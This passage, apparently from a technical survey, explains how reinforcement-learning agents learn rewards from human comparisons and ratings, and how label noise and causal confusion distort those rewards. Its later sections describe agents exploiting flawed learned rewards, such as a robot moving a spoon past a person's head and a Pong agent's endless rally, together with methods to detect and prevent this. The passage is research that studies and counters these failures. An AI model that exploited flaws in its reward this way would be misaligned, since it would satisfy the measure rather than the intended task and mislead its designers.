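The first factor is the chance that comparison 1 ranks first, and the second is the chance that comparison 2 ranks above the fixed 0. If the model gives d₁ = 2 and d₂ = 1, P is 0.49 and the loss is 0.72. If the differences are swapped, P falls to 0.22 and the loss rises to 1.53. The Bradley–Terry loss would be 0.44 in both cases. When a group has only one comparison, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry, so the designer can mix answers with and without a strength signal.

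In simulations with artificial response times, the method matched Bradley–Terry's accuracy with 61–83% of the data. Kaufmann and colleagues then tested it on people's comparisons of text, with three different signals:

- Agreement among four annotators improved the score on a separate benchmark by 3.0 percentage points, and matched the Bradley–Terry score with about 30% fewer pairs.
- Annotators' own statements that a preference was slight or clear gave a gain of 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant.
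- Response times did not help, possibly because the annotators also had to fill in other fields, which affected the timing.

Measuring agreement takes many more answers for a designer who would otherwise ask one person per pair. Even with 30% fewer pairs, collecting four answers to each would take 2.8 times as many answers in total. On three simulated robots and a driving task, policies generally improved, but the differences were often within the margin of error. Those tests measured preference strength by the true difference in returns, which a designer with a new task would not have.

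### Learning from ranked ratings

Ratings need a different loss from comparisons. An earlier rating-based method, by White and colleagues, sets boundaries between grades and pushes each episode's predicted return towards the middle of its grade. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* introduces R4, which uses only the order of the grades. R4 picks one episode from each grade and ranks the episodes by predicted return. Its loss is the average squared difference between each episode's rank and its grade.

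For example, suppose three episodes have grades 1, 2 and 0, where 2 is best, and their predicted returns rank them 0, 2 and 1. The loss is [(0 − 1)² + (2 − 2)² + (1 − 0)²]/3 = 0.67. Ordinary ranks are whole numbers, so a small change in the reward usually leaves them unchanged and gives the software no direction for improvement. R4 replaces them with "soft" ranks that change smoothly. For predicted returns of 3.2, 1.0 and 4.5, these might be 1.5, 0.7 and 2.5 instead of 1, 0 and 2.

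The paper proves that, if the grades contain no errors and the model can represent the rater's true reward, the rewards that minimize the loss are exactly those that order the graded episodes correctly. Rewards other than the true one can also produce this order, so R4 can have the same trouble with rare large successes as plain comparisons. Adding a constant to the reward at every step also leaves the ranking unchanged if the episodes have equal length. In the paper's user study, R4 did better than the earlier method despite wide variation between participants.

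### Accurate predictions and bad policies

Designers usually check a reward model by how well it predicts comparisons left out of the fitting. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, showed that a model can pass this test and still train a very bad policy. They fitted networks to 52,326 comparisons per task, made by a program that knew the true reward:

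| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

The learning algorithm did not cause the failure, because in all three tasks the learned reward gave the bad policy a higher return than it gave the policy trained on the true reward. On the reaching task, the returns were 45 and 3.4.

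The cause was *causal confusion*, in which a model relies on something that merely accompanies good behaviour in the data. In the feeding task, the spoon approached from in front of the face in nearly every recording. Let d be the spoon's distance in cm in front of the mouth, negative when the spoon is behind it. The right reward for closeness is −|d|, but the network learned something more like −d. The two are equal whenever the spoon is at or in front of the mouth, so comparisons among those positions can't reveal the error. At 20 cm behind the mouth, −|d| is −20 while −d is +20, and the robot learned to move the spoon past the person's head. In the reaching task, fast-moving arms had slightly higher rewards in the data, and the robot learned to fold its arm and spin.

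The held-out comparisons did not reveal these errors because they came from the same kinds of behaviour as the training data. Training then pushed the policy towards the highest reward it could reach, which led it to situations that no comparison had covered. Even very high accuracy was a poor guide to how good the policy would be, as some models with 99.5% accuracy produced worse policies than models with 98.5%.

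Tien and colleagues tested which conditions made the problem worse. Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, greatly improved the reaching policy. It did not help with feeding, because the misleading input was the spoon's position, which the reward depends on. Larger networks did not reliably help. Noisy answers made the policies much worse, even though the reward model's accuracy stayed high.

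Leaving inputs out of the reward model also hurt performance. When the researchers hid the food from the reward model, feeding success fell from 97% to 4%, because the robot spilled the food and still brought the spoon to the mouth. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the food, so the reward model needed information that the policy could do without. For scratching, more data and perfect answers were not enough, and performance improved sharply only when the researchers added an input that directly indicated whether a scratch had occurred.

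These experiments collected all the comparisons before training began, from an expert policy with varying amounts of random action. If comparisons were also collected during training, as is usual, labellers would soon see clips of the spinning arm and could reject them, so the failures might not last. Tien and colleagues suggest this as a remedy but explored it only briefly. A quick check before training is to score deliberately odd behaviour, such as a lander that spins or flies away from the pad, and see whether the model ranks it below an ordinary landing.

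## Wrong and inconsistent comparisons

Replacing a noisy score with comparisons may only exchange one kind of noise for another. The lander's faulty leg sensor records one soft landing in ten as a crash, and a tired labeller may choose the wrong clip just as often. *Label noise* means comparisons that contradict the labeller's own standard or the task objective.

Label noise can do more lasting damage than reward noise. A random error in a score affects one episode, and errors in later episodes tend to cancel it. A wrong comparison enters the reward model's training data, and the policy then trains on that model for thousands of episodes. If each comparison has a 10% chance of being wrong and nine cover the same situation, the chance that most of them are wrong is about 0.1%. With only one comparison, the chance is 10%, and training the policy further on the same reward model doesn't correct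 the mistake.

### Kinds of error

*Random slips* are mistakes that are equally likely on every pair. *Short-sighted judgement* puts too much weight on the end of a clip, so a steady descent with a late wobble is ranked below a wild one that ends upright. *Errors on similar pairs* happen because the clips hardly differ, and each error does little harm because either order is nearly right.

Other errors depend on features of the behaviour. A labeller who can't judge touchdown speed from a video may keep preferring fast descents that end in a hard landing. Labellers may also disagree because one cares about fuel and another about gentleness. Neither has made a mistake, although at least one has different priorities from the designer.

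As with a noisy score, collecting more answers reduces only the errors that average out. These include random slips and mistakes in comparing similar options, as long as labellers are right more often than wrong.

### B-Pref's simulated labellers

The usual test for label noise comes from *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021). Its simulated labellers are programs that answer using the true reward, and each differs from the perfect "Oracle" in one way.

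| Labeller | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with the higher total reward |
| Mistake | Gives the opposite answer 10% of the time |
| Stoc | Picks at random, with Bradley–Terry probabilities |
| Myopic | Multiplies a step's reward by 0.9 for each step that follows it in the clip |
| Equal | Declares a tie when the totals are close |
| Skip | Declines to answer when both totals are low |

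Stoc errs mostly on pairs of similar clips. Myopic would give the last 10 steps of a 75-step lander clip about 65% of the total weight.

Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and an updated version of the 2017 method by Christiano and colleagues on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Both algorithms did fairly well with Oracle, Equal and Skip, but often did badly with Mistake and Stoc. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* that PEBBLE's performance drops by 20% when 10% of the labels are wrong. In *RIME*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) also single out Mistake as especially harmful.

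Stoc follows the same formula that the algorithms assume, so the harm probably comes from answers that contain less information, not from a wrong model of the labeller. On a four-legged robot, Equal and Skip gave better results than Oracle. Oracle has to name a winner even when the difference is trivial, and the usual loss treats that answer like any other. The result supports giving people a "tie" button.

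### Allowing for random answers

The simplest remedy changes the formula for the labeller's choice. Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers are random, so half of those are right by chance. If p is the Bradley–Terry probability of an answer, the corrected probability is

p′ = 0.9p + 0.05.

Suppose the model gives clip A a total 10 points higher than clip B, and the labeller picks B by mistake. The plain formula gives this answer a probability of 0.000045 and a loss of 10. The corrected formula gives it a probability of 0.05 and a loss of 3. However large the gap between the totals becomes, the loss for a wrong label can't exceed −ln 0.05, or about 3.

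Narrowing the gap from 10 to 9 reduces the plain loss by 1 but the corrected loss by only 0.0014, so a single odd label has almost no effect on a reward that many other answers support. But a correct label also has almost no effect if the model is confidently wrong.

Label smoothing, which looks similar, replaces the target probabilities of 1 and 0 with values such as 0.95 and 0.05, but it doesn't set this limit. The wrong label in the example would still have a loss of 9.5, and the loss would keep growing with the gap. Lee and colleagues found that label smoothing didn't help with wrong labels.

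### Filtering suspect labels

RIME, the method of Cheng and colleagues, looks for labels to which the current reward model assigns a very low probability. Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise individual errors, so a label with an unusually high loss is more likely to be wrong.

The threshold comes from a short derivation. If every correct label has a loss of at most ρ, the model gives each correct answer a probability of at least e^(−ρ). The opposite answer has a probability of at most 1 − e^(−ρ), so a wrong label has a loss of at least

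−ln(1 − e^(−ρ)) ≈ −ln ρ + ρ/2.

With ρ = 0.3, the threshold is about 1.35, which corresponds to a predicted probability of 0.26 for the label. RIME estimates ρ from the labels it accepted as correct at the last update. It then raises the threshold by a multiple of the standard deviation of the losses, because correct labels for new behaviour can have high losses. The multiple shrinks during training, so the filter becomes stricter. RIME trains on labels whose loss is below the threshold, reverses those whose loss is above a second, much higher threshold, and leaves out the rest.

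Like the label check that Ghosh and colleagues used, this filter can reinforce the reward model's confident mistakes, so Cheng and colleagues give the model a better starting point. Before any comparisons, the agent is rewarded for reaching unfamiliar states, and the reward model learns to predict that reward. With 30% wrong labels on two walking tasks, this reduced the drop in performance when training on comparisons began. On six robot tasks with randomly reversed labels, RIME did better than earlier methods.

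### Cutting away rewards that fit badly

Xie and colleagues judge candidate rewards by how many answers they match, rather than judging individual labels. Their method starts with all the rewards that a network can represent. After each batch of comparisons, it removes those that contradict more answers than the designer allows. Without this allowance, a single wrong label would permanently remove the true reward. With batches of 10 and an allowance of 20%, a reward stays if it agrees with at least eight answers.

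The software can't list every possible network, so it searches for 16 that pass all the batches so far. It requests comparisons only for pairs where at least five of these networks prefer each option.

In the experiments, a program with the true reward gave the answers, some of which were wrong. A planner chose actions using the learned reward. The baseline learned its reward with PEBBLE's method. The table gives average scores over five runs.

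| Task | True reward | Baseline, no errors | Batch cutting, no errors | Baseline, 30% errors | Batch cutting, 30% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole | 149 | 143 | 138 | 43 | 111 |
| Walking | 473 | 444 | 459 | 277 | 417 |
| Humanoid standing up | 210 | 107 | 135 | 69 | 107 |

Batch cutting lost much less than the baseline on all three tasks, but the researchers gave it an advantage by setting the allowance to the true error rate. On the walking task with 20% errors, an allowance of 30% worked about as well as the correct 20%, while an allowance of zero did much worse.

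Xie and colleagues prove that the true reward always survives if no batch contains more errors than the allowance. This condition is hard to meet with real people. If each answer independently has a 20% chance of being wrong, about a third of batches of 10 contain more than two errors. The chance that ten batches in a row all stay within the allowance is 2% if the allowance is 20%, and 28% if it is 30%. Rewards close to the true one may still survive, so the method can work without the guarantee.

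### Several rewards for several standards

RIME and batch cutting both assume that each question has one right answer. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses labels from 100 crowdworkers, who may apply different standards or change their minds. A single reward model would average these standards, so PrefMoE trains four reward models, called *experts*, on top of a shared network. Another part of the network, the *router*, uses the whole clip to set each expert's weight. If the weights are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and the experts' rewards for a step are 2, 0, 1 and −1, the final reward for that step is 1.4. A penalty during training keeps one expert from dominating on every clip.

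PrefMoE had the highest average score in each of three groups of tasks (simulated running robots, mazes and robot arms), although no method was best on every task. It also beat an adapted version of RIME, but that version scored each step separately, while PrefMoE scores steps in the context of the clip. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the benefit of having several experts.

PrefMoE's router takes the behaviour as input, but not the identity of the person who judged it. PrefMoE can therefore learn that people judge fast running by one standard and slow walking by another, but if two people disagree about the same pair, it still has to use the same reward for both people.

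The alternative is to train a separate reward model for each person. *To Go Far, Go Together* (Kim and Choi, 2026) did this for 12 simulated users who wanted robots to move in different ways. When the labels contained B-Pref's noise, average satisfaction after ordinary training fell from 0.34 to 0.31 on one task but rose from 0.25 to 0.31 on another, so the noise was not consistently harmful. Separate models suit a product that can behave differently for each user, but a lander needs a single policy, so the designer has to decide whose standard to use.

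### Soft-TAC

Muslimani and colleagues turned TAC, their score for agreement between a reward and a person, into a loss for training reward models. For each pair, let G_A and G_B be the returns that the model gives to the two clips, and let y be 1 if the labeller picked A and −1 if they picked B. The loss is

L = 1 − average of y · tanh[α(G_A − G_B)],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, and α sets how steep it is. A pair that the model orders correctly by a wide margin adds almost nothing to the loss, and one that it orders wrongly by a wide margin adds almost 2. As α grows, the loss approaches twice the share of pairs in the wrong order.

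The next table shows how strongly a wrong label changes the reward model under three losses. The first column is how much higher the model scores the clip the labeller rejected, and the other columns show how fast each loss falls as that gap narrows.

| Gap | Bradley–Terry | With 10% random answers | Soft-TAC, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.0002 |
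| 10 | 1.00 | 0.0008 | under 0.0001 |

Soft-TAC ignores contradictory labels much sooner than the random-answer correction does. It can therefore also ignore correct labels sooner if the model starts out wrong.

Muslimani and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, wrong labels don't change which reward minimises the expected loss. Suppose people should prefer A to B but choose B with probability η. As α grows large, the expected loss approaches 2η for a reward that ranks A first and 2(1 − η) for one that ranks B first. The correct order has the lower loss whenever η is below one half. If that holds for every pair, a reward that orders them all correctly minimises the total expected loss, even if η varies between pairs.

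The proof relies on three assumptions that may fail in practice:

- **A reward that fits perfectly.** Suppose the model can order either 60 pairs of one kind correctly or 40 of another, but not both. With correct labels it should choose the 60. If 40% of the labels in the larger group and 10% in the smaller group are wrong, choosing the 60 contradicts 60 labels on average, and choosing the 40 contradicts only 40. The noise has changed the best reward.
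- **Error rates below one half on every pair.** A labeller who is usually fooled by fast descents breaks this condition for those clips, even if their overall error rate is low.
- **Unlimited steepness.** At the limit, the loss only counts wrongly ordered pairs, so the software can't improve it in small steps, just as with R4's whole-number ranks. The experiments used α = 1. Larger rewards have the same effect as a larger α, so a model can move towards the limit, but the theorem doesn't guarantee anything at a finite setting.

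A small example in the paper also shows how the loss affects the scale of rewards. It fits one weight to five comparisons, one of them wrong. The weight reached about 2.3 with Soft-TAC but rose only slightly with the Bradley–Terry loss, for which the best weight works out to about 0.53. Both weights are positive, so they would give the same best policy if the reward had no other terms.

The scale matters when other terms have fixed weights, as in the tests on *Gran Turismo 7*, a realistic racing game. To teach fast driving, the researchers fitted only the weight for progress along the track, using 1,429 comparisons that a program made from lap times. Soft-TAC raised this weight to 7.0 from the hand-written reward's 1.0, while the Bradley–Terry loss lowered it to 0.5.

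| Task and measure | Soft-TAC | Bradley–Terry loss | Hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander, landings on the pad | 70% | 50% | 100% |
| Reacher, return | −23.3 | −30.6 | −3.5 |
| Hopper, return | 1,011 | 991 | 2,540 |
| Gran Turismo 7, lap time | 270.7 s | 277.7 s | 276.0 s |

Only the racing result was statistically significant. The researchers attributed it to a minority of comparisons that the model couldn't fit, which kept the weight lower under the Bradley–Terry loss. A run with a hand-written weight of 7 would show whether the benefit came from the comparisons or just from rewarding progress more.

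In a second racing test, experts ranked videos from most aggressive to most timid, which gave 118 comparisons. The aggressive agents trained with Soft-TAC left the track more often than those trained with the other two rewards, but didn't finish significantly higher. The timid Soft-TAC agents had fewer collisions than agents trained on the hand-written reward, but finished further back.

On Lunar Lander, both models learned from the expert's comparisons in the earlier user study. For Reacher, a simulated robot arm, and Hopper, a one-legged robot, the researchers converted ratings from 13 participants into thousands of pairs for each robot. These experiments used the errors already in the data and didn't vary the error rate, so they don't directly test the noise theorem.

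### Errors that depend on the behaviour

Most tests of noise-resistant methods reverse labels at random. Li, Kethireddy and Das (January 2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, simulated errors that depend on what the clips contain. These errors were more common when two clips were similar, when the robots' joint forces differed in size, or when the reward model gave both clips nearly equal totals. They tested six robot tasks with error rates from 10% to 40%.

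In most of these settings, a method with no noise filter did better than RIME. The comparison methods included PEBBLE, which RIME builds on, so the filter itself may have done harm. A likely reason is that RIME looks for wrong labels by their high loss. If the model gives two clips equal totals, a wrong label has a loss of only 0.69, well below the threshold of 1.35 in the earlier example, so the filter keeps it. The filter may also discard a correct label about unfamiliar behaviour. On a walking robot, however, RIME coped better with patterned errors linked to joint forces than with random errors, and the difference grew with the error rate.

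Some simulated labellers are wrong more often than a confused person would be. In one version, the chance of a wrong answer is 1/d², capped at 1, where d is the distance between the recorded clips. This labeller is therefore always wrong about the most similar pairs, whereas someone who can't tell two clips apart would be right about half the time. These error rates also break the second assumption of the Soft-TAC theorem. However, Li and colleagues found that errors by language models acting as judges resembled feature-dependent noise, so designers who use such models should not expect the models' mistakes to be random.

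### What to measure first

Before choosing a remedy, the designer can measure how consistent the answers are. The first test shows each labeller some of the same pairs again, in a later session and with the clips swapped. If each answer has an independent chance e of being a slip, two answers to the same question agree with probability

a = (1 − e)² + e².

For example, 82% agreement implies a slip rate of 10%. Repeating 50 short pairs takes about three and a half minutes and costs a little over $1 at the wages in the lander plan. The estimate is rough, since 41 matches out of 50 are consistent with slip rates from about 5% to 19%.

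The second test gives the same pairs to two labellers. If both have a slip rate of 10% and share a standard, they should also agree on 82% of pairs. If they agree on only 70%, their standards probably differ on about 19% of pairs, because the chance of agreement on those pairs is 18% instead of 82%. The designer should then watch the disputed clips and clarify the instructions, or decide which standard to follow.

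Neither test detects an error that all labellers make consistently. Two labellers who can't see touchdown speed may agree perfectly and both be wrong. To detect such errors, the designer needs a few pairs with known answers, such as landings with a recorded impact speed, and should check the error rate separately for each kind of pair. If labellers are wrong more than half the time on hard landings, showing the speed on the screen will help more than changing the loss.

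## Training the policy on a learned reward

A learned reward changes whenever new comparisons arrive, whereas a learning algorithm can treat a hand-written reward as a fixed part of the task. The policy trained on the learned reward also produces the behaviour that labellers see next, so the designer has to manage two learning processes that depend on each other.

### The online procedure

Most methods follow the pattern that Christiano and colleagues set in 2017. The basic loop is to produce behavior, compare examples of it, fit a reward to the comparisons and train the policy on that reward. For the lander, this loop expands into six steps.

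1. **Produce varied behaviour.** Most flights by an untrained lander look alike, so comparing them teaches the reward model little. *PEBBLE* (2021) adds a phase before the first comparisons in which the policy learns only to reach many different states.
2. **Collect the first comparisons.** Labellers compare clips from these flights. For Atari games, Christiano and colleagues collected 500 of their 5,500 comparisons at this stage.
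3. **Fit the reward model.** The software fits the model before the policy starts to train on it. A policy that trains on an unfitted reward may pick up bad habits that it never loses.
4. **Normalise the rewards.** The software shifts and rescales the model's outputs so that their mean and spread stay the same after every refit.
5. **Update the policy.** An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm trains on the normalised rewards.
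6. **Compare new behaviour.** Labellers compare clips from the latest flights, and the procedure returns to step 3.

The exploration phase in step 1 maximises the *entropy* of the states the policy visits, H(s) = −E[log p(s)], where p(s) is the share of time it spends in state s. If the lander's screen had only four regions, the entropy would be 0 for a craft that stayed in one and ln 4, or 1.39, for a craft that spent equal time in each. A craft that explores the whole screen may still rarely touch the pad, so the first comparisons can teach the reward model that spinning is bad, but probably not what makes a gentle landing.

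For each model in step 3, Christiano and colleagues held out about 37% of the comparisons for validation. They penalised large weights in the network and adjusted the penalty to keep the loss on the held-out comparisons between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the others. A much higher ratio would suggest that the network was memorising individual answers.

Normalisation is necessary because comparisons do not determine the scale of the reward. If the rewards have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4, a reward of 12 becomes (12 − 10)/4 = 0.5. Without this step, a refit that doubled every reward would also double the size of the policy updates. A designer who averages several reward models should normalise each one first, or the one with the largest scale will dominate the average. Subtracting the mean can still distort the task if episodes vary in length.

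The policy also has to keep exploring. Christiano and colleagues added a small bonus for keeping actions partly random, because a policy that has settled on one way of flying is unlikely to try another that the reward now favours.

### Why a changing reward unsettles value estimates

Many learning algorithms estimate the *value* of each action, which is the average return that follows it. Values are sums of rewards, so existing estimates become outdated when the reward model changes.

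Christiano and colleagues limited this problem by using *on-policy* algorithms, which learn from the current policy's latest episodes and discard them. This keeps the rewards recent, but the agent needs a great deal of simulated experience. *Off-policy* algorithms need less because they store past steps in a *replay buffer* and learn from them repeatedly. However, the stored steps keep rewards from older versions of the reward model unless the software updates them.

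Suppose an early reward model gives the lander 0.3 for each step of hovering, and new comparisons change this to −0.1. With γ = 0.99, the value of hovering indefinitely is r/(1 − 0.99), so it should fall from 30 to −10. If 90% of the hovering steps in the buffer still have the old reward, the average reward is 0.26 and the estimated value settles near 26. The estimate stays positive until three-quarters of those steps have the new reward.

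PEBBLE recomputes the reward of every stored step each time the reward model changes. This takes some computing time but requires no new flights or answers. The value estimates still take a while to adjust, but they are no longer trained on a mix of rewards from old and new versions of the model.

In the B-Pref tests, Lee and colleagues compared PEBBLE with the updated, on-policy version of the 2017 method, giving both the same exploration phase and the same way of choosing pairs. PEBBLE did better on most tasks, with the largest gains on robot arms. The two methods use different learning algorithms, so the result supports PEBBLE's overall design but doesn't show how much of the gain comes from relabelling.

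### A schedule for the comparisons

The designer needs many comparisons early, when the reward model knows almost nothing, and some later, when the policy reaches new situations. One simple rule makes the query rate fall in proportion to 1/t, where t is the elapsed training time. The number of comparisons between t and 2t is then

∫ (k/s) ds = k ln 2, with s running from t to 2t,

which doesn't depend on t. Each doubling of the training time therefore gets the same number of comparisons. At t = 0 the rate would be infinite, so the designer starts the clock at a positive number. With a start of 20,000 steps, the 700 comparisons for the lander could divide like this:

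| Training steps | Comparisons | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 | |
| 0 to 20,000 | 100 | 200 steps |
| 20,000 to 60,000 | 100 | 400 steps |
| 60,000 to 140,000 | 100 | 800 steps |
| 140,000 to 300,000 | 100 | 1,600 steps |
| 300,000 to 620,000 | 100 | 3,200 steps |
| 620,000 to 1,260,000 | 100 | 6,400 steps |

An even schedule would put only about 10 of the 600 later comparisons in the first 20,000 steps, and about 305 in the last stretch. To collect a quarter of the comparisons from the untrained policy, as planned earlier, the designer could ask for 175 before training and 87 or 88 in each stretch.

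Christiano and colleagues used a rule of this type. On the robot tasks, the rate after T steps was proportional to 1/(T + 2,000,000), so it fell to half its initial value after 2 million steps and to a quarter after 6 million. On Atari, they also fitted the reward model to only the latest 3,000 answers, so that many older answers could not outweigh the new ones.

The exact schedule of queries may not matter much. Lee and colleagues compared falling, even and rising query rates with the same total number of queries, and in most tasks neither the falling nor the rising rate did much better than the even one. Their labeller was a program that never made mistakes. The designer can probably fit the schedule around the labellers' working hours, as long as comparisons keep arriving while the policy changes.

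### The endless rally

In one experiment, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training. In the video game *Pong*, some of the resulting agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them. They returned the ball in the same pattern over and over, in extremely long rallies.

The researchers explain that the policy had moved away from the behaviour in the early clips, and the reward model had captured only part of the true reward. Suppose it had learned −1 for losing a point and 0 for everything else. An endless rally and a 21–0 win would both have a return of 0, so the agent would have no reason to try to win. This is reward exploitation, even though the learned reward correctly penalises every lost point. A labeller who compared the rally with a clip of a winning shot could have supplied the missing part, but labelling had stopped by then.

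### Signs that the policy is exploiting the reward

*Goodhart's law* is the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once someone optimises for it. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a learned reward typically follows this pattern: as training continues, the predicted reward keeps rising while people's actual preference for the behaviour levels off and may then fall. The same source recommends judging the final system with fresh human answers. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes an easier check, which is to measure the gap between the reward model used in training and a separate one that the policy never trained on. This check can miss errors that both models share.

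For the lander, the designer could save the policy at intervals and ask labellers to compare 50 pairs of whole flights. Each pair would have one flight from the latest policy and one from an earlier version, without labels showing which is which. The comparisons take about 13 minutes. If the reward model predicts that the new policy wins 90% of the pairs and people choose it in 25 of the 50, the true rate is probably between 36% and 64%, so the prediction is wrong. The designer should score both policies with the same version of the reward model, because normalising after each refit makes scores from different versions incomparable.

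The predicted reward doesn't always rise when a policy exploits it. *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) studies simulated robots that choose actions by search. At each step, a policy that copies demonstrations produces a plan. The software makes 256 random variations of that plan, scores them with a learned reward, and acts on their weighted average. Harder search puts more weight on the highest-scoring variations. The experiment keeps the reward model fixed and changes only how strongly the software optimises it, which is difficult to do when training a policy.

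For a task in which a robot arm had to open a drawer, one of the researchers compared 300 pairs of clips. When the researcher chose a winner, the choice matched the true reward 97.6% of the time, and the reward model was 97% accurate on held-out comparisons. The drawer opened in all 20 runs with gentle search but never with hard search, although hard search on the true reward always succeeded. The reward model's estimate of the episode also fell, so a designer watching for it to rise would have missed the problem.

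Bakshi and Bose traced the failure partly to the 55 pairs that the labeller could not tell apart. Hard search opened the drawer in six of ten runs when a program labelled all 300 pairs by their true order, but it never did when they left out those 55. The search has to choose between plans that differ only slightly, so it depends on distinctions that the labeller couldn't make.

Another reward model, fitted to 500 simulated answers, had 88% accuracy on held-out comparisons. But among the plans the search was choosing between, its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true returns. If both are roughly Gaussian, the model would order about 52% of pairs of plans correctly. Some drop is expected because similar plans are harder to rank than random clips, but the held-out accuracy didn't show how large the drop would be.

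### Responses to exploitation

The most direct response is to collect comparisons of the behaviour that exploits the reward. Another is to fit several reward models and subtract a penalty where they disagree. The designer can also limit how far the policy moves from one that is known to behave acceptably, or stop training early. Bakshi and Bose tested versions of these on the drawer task with hard search:

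| Response | 500 simulated answers | 300 human answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Penalty for disagreement among five models | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Limit on search, set from 100 correctly ranked pairs | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Half the answers on the planner's own behaviour | 8 of 10 | not tested |
| The same, with the disagreement penalty | 10 of 10 | not tested |

The numbers are counts of runs in which the drawer opened. The disagreement penalty helps when the models make different mistakes, but models fitted to the same answers tend to make the same mistakes.

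The limit on search comes from an inequality. If the reward model's error has standard deviation σ across the plans, the true gain from choosing the best k of N plans can fall short of the predicted gain by at most

σ √(N/k − 1).

Suppose the scores of 256 plans have a standard deviation of 1 and σ is 0.5. Averaging over the better half has a predicted gain of about 0.8 and a possible shortfall of 0.5, so the true gain is at least 0.3. Choosing only the top plan has a predicted gain of about 2.8 but a possible shortfall of 8. This worst case is unlikely, but a robot that makes hundreds of choices per episode has many chances to encounter a bad case.

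The rule in the table estimates the error from 100 ranked pairs of plans and limits the search to what the inequality allows. With the human answers, it found no safe level of search and averaged the plans instead, which was enough to open the drawer. On a window-opening task, it restricted the search too much, and searching hard would have helped.

The rankings for this rule came from the true reward, which a designer with a new task would not have. The drawer opened in only five of ten runs when the person who had labelled the training data ranked the pairs instead, but in all ten when the other researcher ranked them. A labeller can't reveal errors that come from their own blind spots, so someone else should do the checking. These were simulations with two human labellers, both of whom co-wrote the paper, and most results come from 10 or 20 runs.

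### Rewards fitted to sums but used one step at a time

Even if the policy doesn't exploit errors in the learned reward, that reward can be a poor guide to individual steps. The comparisons constrain only the total for each clip, while most learning algorithms use the reward for one step at a time. If the total for a five-step clip should be 5, the model can give 1 to every step, or 10 to the first, −5 to the last and 0 to the rest. Working out which steps deserve credit for the total is the *credit-assignment problem*. A few hundred comparisons may still let a neural network divide the totals in many different ways.

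Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, avoid using the single-step values. Their method works from recorded segments.

1. The software fits an advantage function to the comparisons, on the assumption that people judge by regret.
2. It adds up the advantages over each recorded segment to get a total, A.
3. It gives the segment a weight of exp(A/λ).
4. It trains the policy to copy the recorded actions, and every step in a segment counts according to the segment's weight.

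λ controls how selective the copying is. Suppose four segments have totals of 2, 1, 0 and −1. With λ = 1, their weights *w* are 7.4, 2.7, 1 and 0.4. The *effective sample size*, (Σw)²/Σw², is 2.1, so the policy learns about as much as it would from two equally weighted segments. Lowering λ to 0.5 reduces the effective sample size to 1.3, and the policy mostly copies the best segment. The designer chooses the effective sample size, and the software finds the λ that produces it.

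Taranovic and colleagues tested the method on ten simulated robot-arm tasks, and also tried versions that weighted each step by its own advantage. The table shows average success rates for a simple network and for a transformer, which processes the segment as a sequence.

| Comparisons | Network | Weights for segments | Weights for single steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Simple | 51% | 40% |
| 50 | Transformer | 52% | 44% |
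| 500 | Simple | 78% | 67% |
| 500 | Transformer | 78% | 63% |

In a further test, they fitted the transformer to 64-step segments and then updated the policy with shorter and shorter pieces. The success rate fell from 78% with 64-step pieces to 64% with 8-step pieces. This is good evidence that the mismatch between totals and single steps lowers performance, because the fitted advantage function was the same each time.

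PAWS had a smaller gain over other methods. With 500 comparisons, the best alternative averaged 73.5%, and copying the data without weights averaged 57%. The labels came from an expert policy's action probabilities, which closely match the regret-based judgement that PAWS assumes. The researchers also collected 50 comparisons per task from each of ten people. PAWS succeeded in 86% of door-opening runs, compared with 77% for the best alternative, but its lead at pressing a button was within the margin of error.

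PAWS cannot distinguish good actions from bad ones within a segment. If a lander descends perfectly for 60 steps and then tips over, PAWS gives every step the same weight. This did little harm in the tests because each recording came from a single policy, which was fairly consistently good or bad. Taranovic and colleagues expect single-step weights to do better when quality varies within a segment. The policy also learns only from recorded actions, so it is unlikely to discover a way of flying that nobody recorded.

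### Updating the policy without a reward model

Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, remove the reward model and use comparisons to update the policy directly. In each round, the current policy produces some episodes, and the software cuts them into segments and pairs them at random. Several judges compare each pair. If a share p of them prefer segment A, the Bradley–Terry model implies that A is better by

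D = ln[p/(1 − p)].

For example, if 40 of 50 judges choose A, D is ln(40/10), or about 1.39. The software then changes the probabilities of the actions in the two segments. It makes larger changes when D is larger, but limits how much any probability can change in one round.

The method assumes that judges consider both the reward within a segment and how well the current policy will do afterwards. This accounts for the car that is about to hit a wall when the clip ends, and unlike the regret model, it doesn't require judges to know the best possible behaviour. But judges make forecasting errors, which matter more when segments are short. With γ = 0.99, discounting reduces a forecast error to 96% of its size for 5-step segments and to 61% for 50-step segments. Longer segments therefore reduce the effect of these errors, but they allow fewer comparisons in the same viewing time. In simulations,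 the best segment length increased with the number of steps judges had time to watch.

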